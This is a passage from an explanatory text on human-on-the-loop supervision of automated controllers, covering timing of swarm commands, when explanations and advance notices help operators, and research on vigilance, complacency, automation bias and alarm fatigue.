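An immediate command makes the robot slow down early and creep towards the 5-metre mark. If the operator waits, the robot keeps moving quickly towards the old goal and passes the new one on the way, so an operator with a 20-second deadline can meet it only by waiting. Sycara reports the same effect in swarms, where operators can meet some deadlines only by delaying the command.

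Waiting does not help in every state. If the new goal were 5 metres behind the robot's starting point, each second of delay would take the robot further away, so the operator should act at once. The 2014 paper proves that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear dynamical systems, and Sycara describes the result as covering all stable linear time-invariant systems. In either case, the proof shows that waiting helps in some states of these systems, but it does not establish how often an operator will encounter them.

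Commands to a swarm are harder to time because its robots don't all pass their new positions at the same moment. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, explain that the algorithm for finding the best moment has to compute how long the swarm would take to converge after commands given at different times. In one of Sycara's examples, where robots changed formation, the best moment was 20.6 seconds after the start, and a command at 10.0 seconds was too early. In another, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the command was delayed.

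### Can people learn the timing?

In the invented example, a command 1.7 seconds too early adds 22 seconds to the total. An operator who waits for the best moment but misses it by more than about four seconds does worse than one who acts immediately. Waiting therefore helps only an operator who can judge the moment reasonably well.

*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people can judge when to send a command to a robot swarm. While a simulated swarm was moving into one formation, participants chose when to command it to form another. They could learn to approximate the computed optimal timing, and displays could improve their performance by showing the variables on which the robots were converging. Sycara suggests that people may need this help because robots changing formation don't move together as a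 flock does, which makes it hard to see where the group is heading.

The participants knew that the goal had changed and which command to give, so the experiment tested only their timing. An operator on the loop must decide when to act and also make the harder judgement of whether the controller has made a mistake, often for a system they rarely command.

Software could choose the timing instead of the operator. Nagavalli and colleagues recommended automated aids for this in 2014, and *On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (2017) presented an algorithm that chooses the order of a swarm's behaviours and how long each lasts. The operator of a web service could similarly ask for ten working servers by 1:00 and let the controller decide when to start them.

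When nobody can compute the best moment to intervene, Hussein and colleagues suggest estimating it from the time since the last intervention and from how cohesive and well directed the swarm is. For a web service, the equivalents might be the time since the last change, the number of servers still starting and whether response times are already falling.

### Which controllers behave like this?

The mathematical result requires a system that settles, responds in proportion to its distance from the goal and follows the same rules throughout. Robots that repeatedly average their positions with their neighbours' can meet these conditions, at least while the same robots stay in contact.

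The proof doesn't cover autoscalers, because they aren't fully linear and changing traffic keeps moving their target. Their basic calculation is proportional, as in an example from Kubernetes' *KEP-4951*, a design proposal, where 100 copies of a program are running at 1.07 times the desired load and the autoscaler calculates that it needs 107. But the autoscaler ignores small deviations, to avoid repeatedly adding and removing copies, and it works in whole copies, within a minimum and a maximum. A script that acts only when response time passes 0.75 seconds is even further from linear, so the proof doesn't cover it either. Some of these controllers may still have states in which waiting helps.

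The advantage of waiting in the robot example also depends on the robot moving faster when its goal is further away. If it always travelled at 1 metre per second, an immediate command would get it there in 4.9 seconds and waiting would gain nothing. Starting servers is more like moving at a constant speed, since a new server takes the same time to start whether the controller orders four or eight. A controller that adds servers gradually, with larger steps when the shortage is greater, would be closer to the original robot example.

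Engineers can, without a proof, find out how their own system behaves by simulating the same command at different moments and comparing the results, including cases where the controller reverses the operator's change.

A controller can also protect the system from badly timed commands. *Connectivity-Preserving Swarm Teleoperation Over A Tree Network With Time-Varying Delays* (2019) describes a controller that, under certain conditions, keeps the swarm connected even when the operator's commands are unpredictable. Likewise, if a server is due within seconds, the web service's controller could cancel it only after the operator confirms that it has failed.

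### Later tests with people

In *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness*, Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues (2016) looked at how long people waited before giving their first command. Participants had ten minutes to gather 25 simulated robots into one cluster in an arena divided by walls, and most could see only what a single robot sensed. Left alone, the robots formed small local clusters, which were easier to lead than scattered robots.

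Three experts waited 43.0 seconds on average and gathered 76% to 99% of the robots, depending on the trial. Three people with an hour's training waited 11.5 seconds and gathered 57% to 69%. Untrained people without an overview waited 3.4 or 5.6 seconds, depending on their group, and did no better than a program that issued random commands.

This fits neglect benevolence, but the experts came from the team that developed the system and had practised for hours, so they may have succeeded for other reasons. Sixteen untrained people who could see the whole arena waited only 11.5 seconds, the same as the trained group, and gathered 90% of the robots. Seeing the state of the swarm seems to have mattered more than a long wait.

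*Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, by Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, varied how much people could intervene, but not when. Its 36 participants used beacons to attract simulated robots, which were choosing the best of several sites the way honeybees choose a nest. Without help, the swarm picked the best site in 34% of simulated runs. People who could place eight beacons at a time succeeded in 25 of 36 trials, and people limited to one succeeded in 22. Too many beacons could keep the swarm from deciding, and it failed to decide in seven trials with eight beacons but only one with a single beacon. Even so, people with more influence were at least as successful overall.

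Ashcraft and colleagues also tried software that limited how many robots a beacon could summon until some had returned with information. With a simulated operator that updated its beliefs, the swarm chose the best site 63% of the time with the limiter, compared with 46% for eight beacons and 42% for one. With real people, the limiter succeeded in 18 of 36 trials, the lowest of the three arrangements, although the overall differences were not statistically significant. Sometimes the swarm was tied between two similar sites and would not have settled however long people waited, but the limiter left them too little influence to break the tie.

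## When do explanations and advance warnings help the operator?

Sometimes an operator needs only a single line of explanation on the dashboard, such as the time until new servers are ready. Most decisions take longer to explain, and reading a longer explanation leaves the operator less time to deal with the problem.

*Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) treats the choice to explain a decision to the operator as a trade-off. An explanation can help the operator understand a questionable decision and judge how far to trust it, but it delays action, and the operator may still make a bad judgement. The controller uses the paper's framework to calculate when an explanation is likely to raise overall utility, and offers one only then.

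### Content, effect and cost

The framework describes an explanation by its content, its effect and its cost. Suppose the web service's controller decides to remove two servers. The content might be a single line giving the current load and the limit that triggered the removal, or a full page with the traffic forecast and the rejected options. The effect is how the explanation changes the operator's understanding and therefore what they do next. The cost is mainly delay, which affects every decision, including good ones, if the controller waits for the operator to finish reading, but only overrides if it goes ahead.

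As in the DCAS model, probabilistic model checking compares the options, which here are acting with and without an explanation. In the notation of the expected-value rule, suppose an explanation changes the operator's chance of overriding a wrong decision from $h$ to $h'$ and the chance of a false override from $f$ to $f'$. It pays when

$$p\,(h'-h)\,G + (1-p)\,(f-f')\,L > e$$

where $e$ is the cost of the explanation per decision, including any harm from the delay. The first term is the value of catching more errors, and the second is the value of making fewer false overrides. Either can be negative.

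When 2% of the controller's decisions are wrong, the operator in the earlier example suspects 39 decisions a day, and 29.4 of those suspicions are mistaken. Suppose the operator now spends 30 seconds, at a cost of 25 cents, reading an explanation before each override. With a discriminating explanation, the operator drops 60% of the mistaken suspicions and only 10% of the justified ones. With an explanation that is persuasive but not discriminating, the operator drops 60% of both. The table shows the daily value of supervision in each case, using the same invented gains and losses as before.

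| Share of decisions that are wrong | No explanation | Discriminating explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +$252 | +$499 | +$19 |
| 1% | −$234 | +$66 | −$174 |

At 2%, the discriminating explanation nearly doubles the value of supervision, while the persuasive one nearly eliminates it. Both make the operator agree with the controller more often, so a company that measured only agreement could mistake one for the other. At 1%, even the persuasive explanation helps a little, because most of the operator's suspicions were mistaken and acting on them lost money. Telling the operator to intervene less often could achieve the same improvement without an explanation to read.

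These figures do not include the harm from late overrides. At 2%, the discriminating explanation is still worth providing if the 30-second delay reduces the $100 gain from each correction by less than about $29.

Explanations that appear only when the operator is suspicious can't help with the 2.4 wrong decisions a day that the operator never suspects. Explaining all 600 daily decisions at 30 seconds each would take five hours and cost $150, so it would have to expose at least 1.5 of those 2.4 errors to pay for itself. One-line explanations that take three seconds each to read would cost $15 a day and pay for themselves if they exposed one more error every six days. A web service could therefore show one line for every decision and the full explanation only when the operator asks.

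A good explanation can also save time. When the faulty sensor made the controller remove a server every minute, the operator took 60 seconds to find the cause and suspended the removals 40 seconds before the system would have crashed. If a 20-second explanation cut the rest of the diagnosis to 15 seconds, the operator could suspend the removals 65 seconds before the crash. A 45-second explanation that didn't shorten the diagnosis would delay the suspension until five seconds after the crash.

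Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* and evaluated the framework on a realistic industrial control system, the kind of software that runs machinery in factories and water treatment plants. They suggest that an explanation can improve the operator's knowledge of the system, which may make the operator better at overriding it. If that knowledge lasts, an explanation that isn't worth the delay for today's decision may still improve decisions over the next month.

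Operators can do some of this learning before anything goes wrong. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a particular behaviour, from global ones, which concern behaviour in general and put the local ones in context. An operator who has learned in training that the controller never removes servers while others are starting doesn't need to read about that rule during a surge.

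### When the explanation rests on bad data

A controller normally explains a decision using the same information it used to make the decision, so its explanations have the same weakness as a dashboard that shares its sensors. With the faulty sensor, the controller might explain that load had fallen to 20%, which would accurately describe its reasoning but not the website's actual load. An operator without an independent probe would have no way to tell that the explanation was wrong, and might accept the bad decision because of it.

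*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) considers Bob, who asks a traffic management system for an explanation because he wants to cross an intersection safely. The paper concludes that the system must be able to prove that both its information and its explanation are correct. A controller can't prove this by consulting the same faulty sensor again, but it can show the operator which readings and assumptions a decision depends on, so that the operator knows what to check.

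A record of past behaviour can help with this. Parra-Ullauri, Garcia-Dominguez and colleagues (2022), in *History-aware explanations*, added a database of the system's changes over time to the MAPE-K loop. The software uses this history to generate explanations, and people can influence the system in response. On the web service, a stuck sensor might look normal at any moment but suspicious after an hour of identical readings. The researchers applied the approach to managing a network and reported encouraging results, and an expert on self-adaptive systems validated it. One expert's opinion is useful feedback on the design, but it can't show how much operators' decisions would improve.

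### Explaining during an attack and giving notice of a task

Two related models concern operators who have work to do themselves. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a news website facing a possible denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with requests so that real visitors can't get through. In the model, an explanation is one step in the system's response, like starting a server. It takes time, but it helps the operator carry out the next step better.

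According to *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020), whether to give the operator an explanation depends on what the operator can do and what the explanation costs. Suppose an explanation takes 30 seconds, an attack costs the site $10 a second, and a successful response saves $2,000. The delay costs $300, so the explanation must raise the operator's chance of success by at least 15 percentage points to be worthwhile. It would be worthwhile for an operator whose chance rises from 50% to 80%, but not for an expert who goes from 90% to 97%, or for a beginner who understands so little of it that their chance rises only from 10% to 20%.

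The 2021 model by Li and colleagues covers preparatory notices, which are sent before a task so that the operator can turn their attention to it and understand its context. The example is a team of people and robots delivering goods. Garlan and Schmerl (2021) describe the model as an extension of the explanation framework. The model has to account for the operator's training and the chance that the operator ignores the notice, and it determines the notice's form and timing.

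| What the message is about | What it is meant to improve | When to send it | When to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A questionable decision | The operator's judgement of whether to override | The operator would probably misjudge the decision without it | The delay or the risk of a worse judgement outweighs the benefit |
| An attack in progress | The operator's ability to carry out the response | The operator would respond much better with it | The attack would do more damage during the delay than a better response would prevent |
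| A task that is coming up | The operator's understanding of the task when it starts | The task would otherwise interrupt an unprepared operator | The operator would probably ignore it or gain little from it |

An advance notice is worth sending only if the task it warns about is likely enough to arise. Suppose a web service may soon need somebody to move a database by hand. An operator who has read a notice can start 30 seconds sooner, but operators ignore 30% of notices, so a notice saves an average of 21 seconds when the task arises. If each notice takes 8 seconds from other work, it saves time overall only when the chance of the task arising is above 8/21, or about 38%. If a second saved during an outage is worth five seconds of ordinary work, this threshold falls to about 8%. Operators may start to ignore more notices if too many turn out to be unnecessary, which would raise the threshold.

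Advance notice could also help an operator who only supervises. In the marketing-email example, a notice at 12:49 that the controller would remove two servers at 12:50 would give the operator a minute to raise the minimum before losing any capacity. After the removal, the operator would have to start two new servers and wait for them.

All three models' predictions depend on how people respond to messages. To find out whether explanations improve people's judgement, researchers have to test them on people.

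### The Carnegie Mellon experiment

A Carnegie Mellon University team led by David Garlan tested contrastive explanations, which compare the software's plan with alternatives it did not choose. *Spotlight on Lablet Research #10*, from SoS-VO, an online community for security research, describes the method and the results. Users can ask why the software chose one plan and not another. The answer gives the expected consequences of each plan in terms that matter to the user and explains the tradeoffs the software made.

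On the web service, an operator might ask why the controller started two servers instead of lowering the dimmer. The answer might be that lowering the dimmer would have saved $2 an hour in server costs but lost $5 an hour in advertising. An operator who knows that the advertising contract ended last night can see that the controller is pursuing an outdated goal. The operator would not have seen this if told only that the chosen plan had the highest utility.

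In the experiment, people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged navigation plans for a robot. Each participant received fixed priorities among three objectives: travel time, safety and intrusiveness. The researchers warned them that the robot might have different priorities. Participants then decided whether each plan was the best available for their assigned priorities. The control group saw only the plan's predicted time, safety and intrusiveness, while the other group also received the full explanation.

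The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with the explanation (95% confidence interval 2.04 to 7.07). Odds can make an effect look larger than it is. If the control group had been right half the time, the explanation group would have been right 79% of the time, with an interval from 67% to 88%. If the control group had been right 70% of the time, the explanation group would have reached about 90%, which would also be a substantial improvement.

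The explanation also raised the average score for correctness and confidence combined, measured from −4 to +4, by 1.73 points (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.42). The negative half of the scale suggests that confident mistakes lose points. If so, people could not have raised this score just by becoming more confident.

This is the most direct evidence here that explanations can help people judge an automated plan. But it doesn't settle whether people rejected more bad plans, because SoS-VO reports one accuracy figure for all plans and doesn't say what share were bad. Suppose the control group was right half the time, so that the estimated improvement would raise accuracy to about 79%. If 80% of the plans were good, people could do about as well by accepting every plan. If only half were good, accepting every plan would give 50% accuracy, and reaching 79% would require people to reject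 at least 58% of the bad plans.

The task was also easier in some ways than supervising a live controller. The participants knew that the robot's goals might be wrong, they had a clear statement of the right ones, and the robot did not carry out its proposed plan while they read. The control group had to decide whether a plan was the best available without seeing how it compared with the alternatives, so a simple table of alternatives might have helped them nearly as much as a full explanation. The researchers measured how long people took to answer, which a controller would need to know to weigh the benefit of an explanation against the time it takes, but the published summary reports only the effects on correctness and confidence.

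### Do explanations expose errors or just win acceptance?

The table of invented values showed that a discriminating explanation and a persuasive one can have opposite effects on the outcome. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves decisions, and they define three measures:

- **The theoretical benchmark** is the best performance that any decision-maker could achieve with the explanation.
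- **The human-complementary value** is the part of the possible gain that people's existing way of deciding doesn't already capture.
- **The behavioural value** is the improvement that giving people the explanation actually causes.

On the web service, an explanation that only repeats the load already on the dashboard has almost no human-complementary value, however clear it is. Suppose instead that an explanation contains enough information to identify every mistaken suspicion. When 2% of decisions are wrong, false overrides lose $588 a day, so preventing them could add at most that much. The operator who drops 60% of mistaken suspicions and 10% of justified ones gains about $257 a day, before subtracting the cost of reading time. The other $331 is lost because of how the operator uses the explanation. A better layout or more training might recover it, but more information wouldn't necessarily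 help.

An experiment can distinguish these effects by measuring accuracy separately from trust. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people, 37 of whom received explanations of a software agent's behaviour in a modified version of the game Crafter. The researchers set out to test whether explanations helped people recognise the causes of the agent's failures more accurately, made them more satisfied with its responses, increased their trust in it and made the task less mentally demanding. Greater trust after a failure would be a bad result unless people also understood the failure better.

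Lammert's *Humans in XAI* reports that explanation strategies increased people's reliance on AI in decisions under uncertainty. Greater reliance helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong, so an increase alone can't show that an explanation works. Experiments on overreliance have to compare reliance in the two cases.

The contrastive form does not guarantee success either. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, note that studies of contrastive and selective explanations have produced inconsistent results, even though researchers widely regard both as easy for people to use. They compared six explanations with different contrastive strategies and attribute the effects to interacting social, cognitive and individual factors. A comparison that helps one operator may therefore do little for another. *In Terms of Explainability* recommends adjusting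 the timing and presentation of an explanation to the person while the system is running. This would require a model of the person, which raises the same measurement and privacy problems as estimating an operator's stress.

An operator could test explanations on their own system by running drills that include known errors and explaining only some of the decisions. If the explanations help the operator spot errors, $h$ should stay high or rise while $f$ falls. If both fall, the explanations are mainly making the operator more likely to accept the controller's decisions.

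### Predicting failure and showing intent

A warning about what will probably happen can be more useful than an account of what has happened, because the operator can still change the outcome. *Explainable Human-Machine Teaming using Model Checking and Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) presents EASE, a method for producing such warnings. In its example, a hospital robot escorts a patient to a waiting room, follows a doctor to fetch equipment and then takes the patient to be examined. The mission may fail if the patient is inattentive, the doctor is far away or the robot's battery is low.

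Checking a detailed model of the mission can take so long that the situation changes first. EASE therefore simulates many combinations of these factors beforehand and uses the results to train a faster program that predicts success or failure. During the mission, that program gives the operator a prediction and ranks the factors behind it. If low battery ranks first, for example, the operator might recharge the robot before it collects the patient. The faster program can be wrong where the original analysis would have been right, so Bersani and colleagues evaluated how much accuracy they lost by saving time and memory. Their evaluation shows that the predictions can arrive in time to be useful, but gives little evidence of how well people would act on them.

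Displays of intent show the operator what the machine is about to do. Walker and colleagues tested a predictive display with people who were steering a swarm and therefore already knew what the robots were supposed to do. An operator supervising a controller would use such a display to find out whether the controller's planned action was wrong.

*Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2025 research plan, proposes an experiment on how much of this information people can handle. Participants in a simulated mission would see different amounts of information about a robot's intentions through a virtual-reality headset. The researcher intends to measure both their performance and their mental effort, possibly through variations in heart rate or a standard workload questionnaire. The results would show whether extra detail eventually does more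 harm than good, but the paper does not include any yet.

### Advocates for safety, ethics and the law

Operators of emergency drones may have to weigh several concerns, such as a falling battery, the privacy of people below and airspace rules. *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) presents RAVEN, a system that gives a language model three roles. The Safety Controller checks for hazards, the Ethical Governor assesses privacy and humanitarian duties, and the Regulatory Auditor checks compliance with flight rules. The prompts for each role include relevant standards and the current mission state.

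When conditions change significantly, RAVEN first uses the language model to select the relevant advocate roles. If the wind reaches 22 miles an hour and the forecast is getting worse, it should select only the Safety Controller, which might advise flying lower and slower. A final step condenses the advice into a short summary for the operator. The researchers refined the system using 15 scenarios, including a baseline with clear weather, working equipment and valid permits. The advocates gave no advice in the baseline, as intended. Withholding advice under normal conditions avoids distracting the operator and may make warnings easier to notice.

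Two drone researchers wrote new scenarios for the evaluation after changes to the system had stopped. In one, a drone had five minutes of battery left and was about to make a forced landing on a neighbour's lawn. The Safety Controller recommended a quick delivery or a safe landing, the Ethical Governor warned against recording private property, and the Regulatory Auditor advised keeping the drone out of the restricted property next to the lawn. An operator concentrating on the battery might well have forgotten the camera, so the extra viewpoints could prevent a mistake. But with five minutes left, the operator also needs to know which warning matters most.

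Even a single advocate can give conflicting advice. When a drone was recording next to a prison, the Ethical Governor advised turning the camera to avoid monitoring it, but also increasing sensor sweeps in case there were undiscovered survivors. Both concerns are reasonable, but the operator still has to decide whether to search near the prison, and the messages include no estimate of how likely a survivor is to be there or how serious a breach it would be to monitor the prison.

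These scenarios show that RAVEN can raise relevant concerns and stay silent when conditions are ideal. To test whether it helps operators, a study would need to give some of them the advice and others only the usual alerts, then compare their decisions and how long they took. The drones' plan would need to be right in some scenarios, because three advocates looking for problems could also encourage needless overrides.

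## Why do operators miss failures, or step in when they should not?

Even an operator with accurate data and a clear explanation can let a bad decision through or cancel a good one. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, traced much of this problem to designers automating the tasks they know how to automate and leaving the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks tend to be hard and come up rarely, usually when something has already gone wrong, so the operator loses the easy tasks and the practice they provided.

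Bainbridge thought monitoring was harder than the rest of the work left to the operator, and called it "an impossible task". A company installs a controller because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the job because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how far to trust the operator's judgement of those decisions. Bainbridge's description fits decisions whose results arrive late, but it is too pessimistic for the web service, where an operator can often check whether the site is fast without checking the controller's reasoning.

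Her paper is five pages long and argues mostly from examples. Later experiments support parts of it and suggest that supervision fails in several ways, which call for different remedies. For example, a rest break may help an operator whose attention has drifted, but not one who has forgotten how to restart a database.

### Attention fades when little happens

Psychologists have studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals, since the 1940s. Bainbridge concluded from this work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. In the study of rare signals that Feng and colleagues used for their drone model, vigilance declined after as little as three minutes. If the web service's improved controller makes six wrong decisions a day, an operator on an eight-hour shift has to catch two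 of them, hours apart.

Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms have to monitor the system instead. But someone then has to notice when an alarm has stopped working, which is no easier than watching a controller that rarely needs attention.

A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a software bug makes every web server slightly slower each hour. The controller adds servers, which keeps the response time at half a second all morning. The operator sees nothing wrong until the last spare server is in use. The site then slows down, and there is no spare capacity left to fix it. Bainbridge described this as camouflage, and recommended that automation should monitor what it controls for unusual movements and fail obviously. A graph of servers in use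 per thousand visitors would have shown the problem hours earlier.

### Reliance on automation that has usually been right

An alert operator may also stop checking because checking has seldom turned anything up. Human factors researchers call this complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Over two experiments, 40 people worked on a computer flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either low or high for some people and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

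After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. The constant routines included poor ones as well as good ones, so steadiness may matter as much as a good record. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Fading attention alone doesn't easily explain this, because monitoring with nothing else to do should have been duller. More likely, people with several tasks moved their attention to the ones that seemed to need it. The sessions lasted only half an hour, though, so they can't show whether people with a single task would have stayed efficient through a whole shift.

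Drivers who supervise a partly automated car must also choose where to look. In their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on, but that the literature as a whole was inconsistent on this and on mental workload.

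People who rely on a system may also accept its suggestions when they are wrong, even with the evidence in front of them. This tendency is called automation bias. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July 2026, in which medical professionals judged how well a treatment for a fictitious disease worked on patients whom an AI had misclassified. They tended to trust the AI even when the results contradicted it. An operator with this bias could see response times rising on a graph and still accept the controller's assessment that the site has spare servers.

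### Losing track of the system

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is going on and what it means. Bainbridge noted that people who run a plant by hand keep in mind its current readings, the predictions they have made and the actions they plan to take. This knowledge takes time to build, and manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once has none of this knowledge. In the earlier example of a faulty sensor, the web service crashed after four minutes, which is less time than those manual operators might spend preparing.

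Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, took over some or all of the choices. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness were slower to make decisions on their own. People who kept more control lost less awareness.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results from lowest to highest, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the result rose consistently with automation, and −1 means that it fell consistently.

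| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

In the 1995 experiment, the correlation was −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness, but workload showed no relationship. Participants became less aware of the task but did not feel less busy.

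The averages combine very different results. Of the nine experiments on taking over from automation, five found that more automation made people worse at it, three found practically no relationship and one found an improvement. The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions, with a correlation of −0.90. That would be a problem for humans on the loop, because their controllers always choose the actions. But only two of the six experiments behind this comparison measured how well people took over, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both.

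Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people recovered worse from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them, even though situation awareness tended to rise with automation. An operator may therefore understand a system without being ready to run it, and a dashboard that improves understanding may do little to prepare the operator to take over.

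Jamieson and Skraaning question whether any of this predicts what happens in complex workplaces. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies reasonably, but argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory results. They would rather derive principles from observations of complex work. The participants are also a reason for some caution, since they were students in 14 of the 18 experiments and experts in only three. A web service's operator probably knows the system far better than a student knows a simulation learned that day. The meta-analysis is good evidence that the trade-off exists, but weak evidence about how large it would be for a particular team.

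### Skills that nobody practises

An operator may correctly identify a problem and still handle it badly. According to Bainbridge, an experienced plant operator changes a setting with few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to the new level, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing back and forth around the target. Timing skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner on taking over, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. On the web service, such an operator might cancel servers that are about to start and order new ones.

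Knowledge also fades without use, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, and that later operators would not have their experience. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

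Written procedures are only a partial substitute, because they can't cover every possibility and the operator has to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the whole discipline, arguing that human factors engineers treat variation in what people do as a liability to control, although procedures and automation would hardly ever work without people who adapt. AWS's engineers had to adapt during the 2025 outage. But the freedom to improvise also produces false overrides, so a company can't expect better results just by encouraging it.

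### Alarm fatigue

Alarms direct an operator's attention to the right place if the operator still believes them. When a fault is rare, most alarms will be false even if the detector is accurate, and people learn to respond slowly or not at all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar problem among users of AI agents, called "approval fatigue", in which people click through so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to what they are permitting.

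A more sensitive alarm can therefore lead the operator to catch fewer errors. The web service's alarm flags 18 decisions a day, including nine of the 12 wrong ones. Suppose an engineer lowers the threshold so that it flags 110 decisions, including 11 of the wrong ones. Reading them all takes three hours and 40 minutes a day instead of 36 minutes. If the operator starts dismissing a third of the flags unread, they will properly review only about seven of the errors, down from nine. The change helps only if the operator keeps reading at least 82% of the flags as carefully as before.

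Bainbridge warned in 1983 that large numbers of flashing red lights confuse people, and she suggested software that analyses alarms before showing them to operators. During a large outage, for example, one message naming the failed network link would be more useful than 300 messages about the servers behind it.

### Distrust after a visible error

Most of these mechanisms make operators miss failures, but distrust makes them override decisions that were right. One memorable mistake may be weak evidence of a controller's error rate, yet it can make an operator suspicious of everything the controller does next. In the earlier example, the operator overrode 5% of right decisions and 80% of wrong ones. If a mistake makes the same operator act on weaker evidence and override 10% of right decisions, the share of wrong decisions overridden rises only to about 89%. When 2% of decisions are wrong,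 supervision then loses 39 cents per decision instead of gaining 42.

Some suspicion of the controller is justified for a while after an error, since errors can come in bursts. Suspicion is harmful when it outlasts the fault, or when it began because the operator mistook a correct decision for an error.

People also override automation for reasons that have little to do with its errors. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She linked this to the value people place on their skills and to the unpleasantness of a job that is very boring but carries great responsibility. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions too.

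In medicine, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that physicians often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, and accept wrong ones that match what they already believed. If so, the same reliance on prior belief can cause both false overrides and missed failures, and telling these physicians to be more or less sceptical of the AI would not remove it.

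### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

In an experiment published in November 2026, the same people made both kinds of mistake. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

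Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. The second procedure is a "cognitive forcing" technique, which makes people think for themselves before a machine can influence them.

In the first block, the physicians were right 81% of the time, but would have scored 90% by always agreeing with the AI. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the wrong one. In the last block, their accuracy fell to 58%, not far above chance, so they accepted a wrong recommendation 42% of the time. In the middle blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided. Physicians using the AI did not match the better of the AI alone and unaided people in any block.

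Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't help. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, people who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Anyone who switched to agree with the AI in that block gave up a correct answer.

A possible explanation is that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent AI doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, though Schlicker and colleagues call this interpretation tentative. Among those who answered first, unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but confidence in those answers fell. Across both groups, confidence dropped sooner than trust in the AI, which fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability unprompted, and 37.5% did when asked directly about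 changes.

Although the participants are called "physicians", 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students. Experience did not change the results, but only 11 participants were senior enough to count as experienced. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make it hard to say what caused the result in the last block.

Supervising a controller differs from this task in two ways that matter more. The physicians were in the loop, because each case waited for their answer. The experiment therefore measures how people judge a recommendation once it has their attention, and doesn't measure how often an operator would fail to look at a decision that had already taken effect. The physicians could also check the AI against the heart sound itself, whereas an operator may have only the controller's own readings. Both differences suggest that operators would miss more failures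 than the physicians did.

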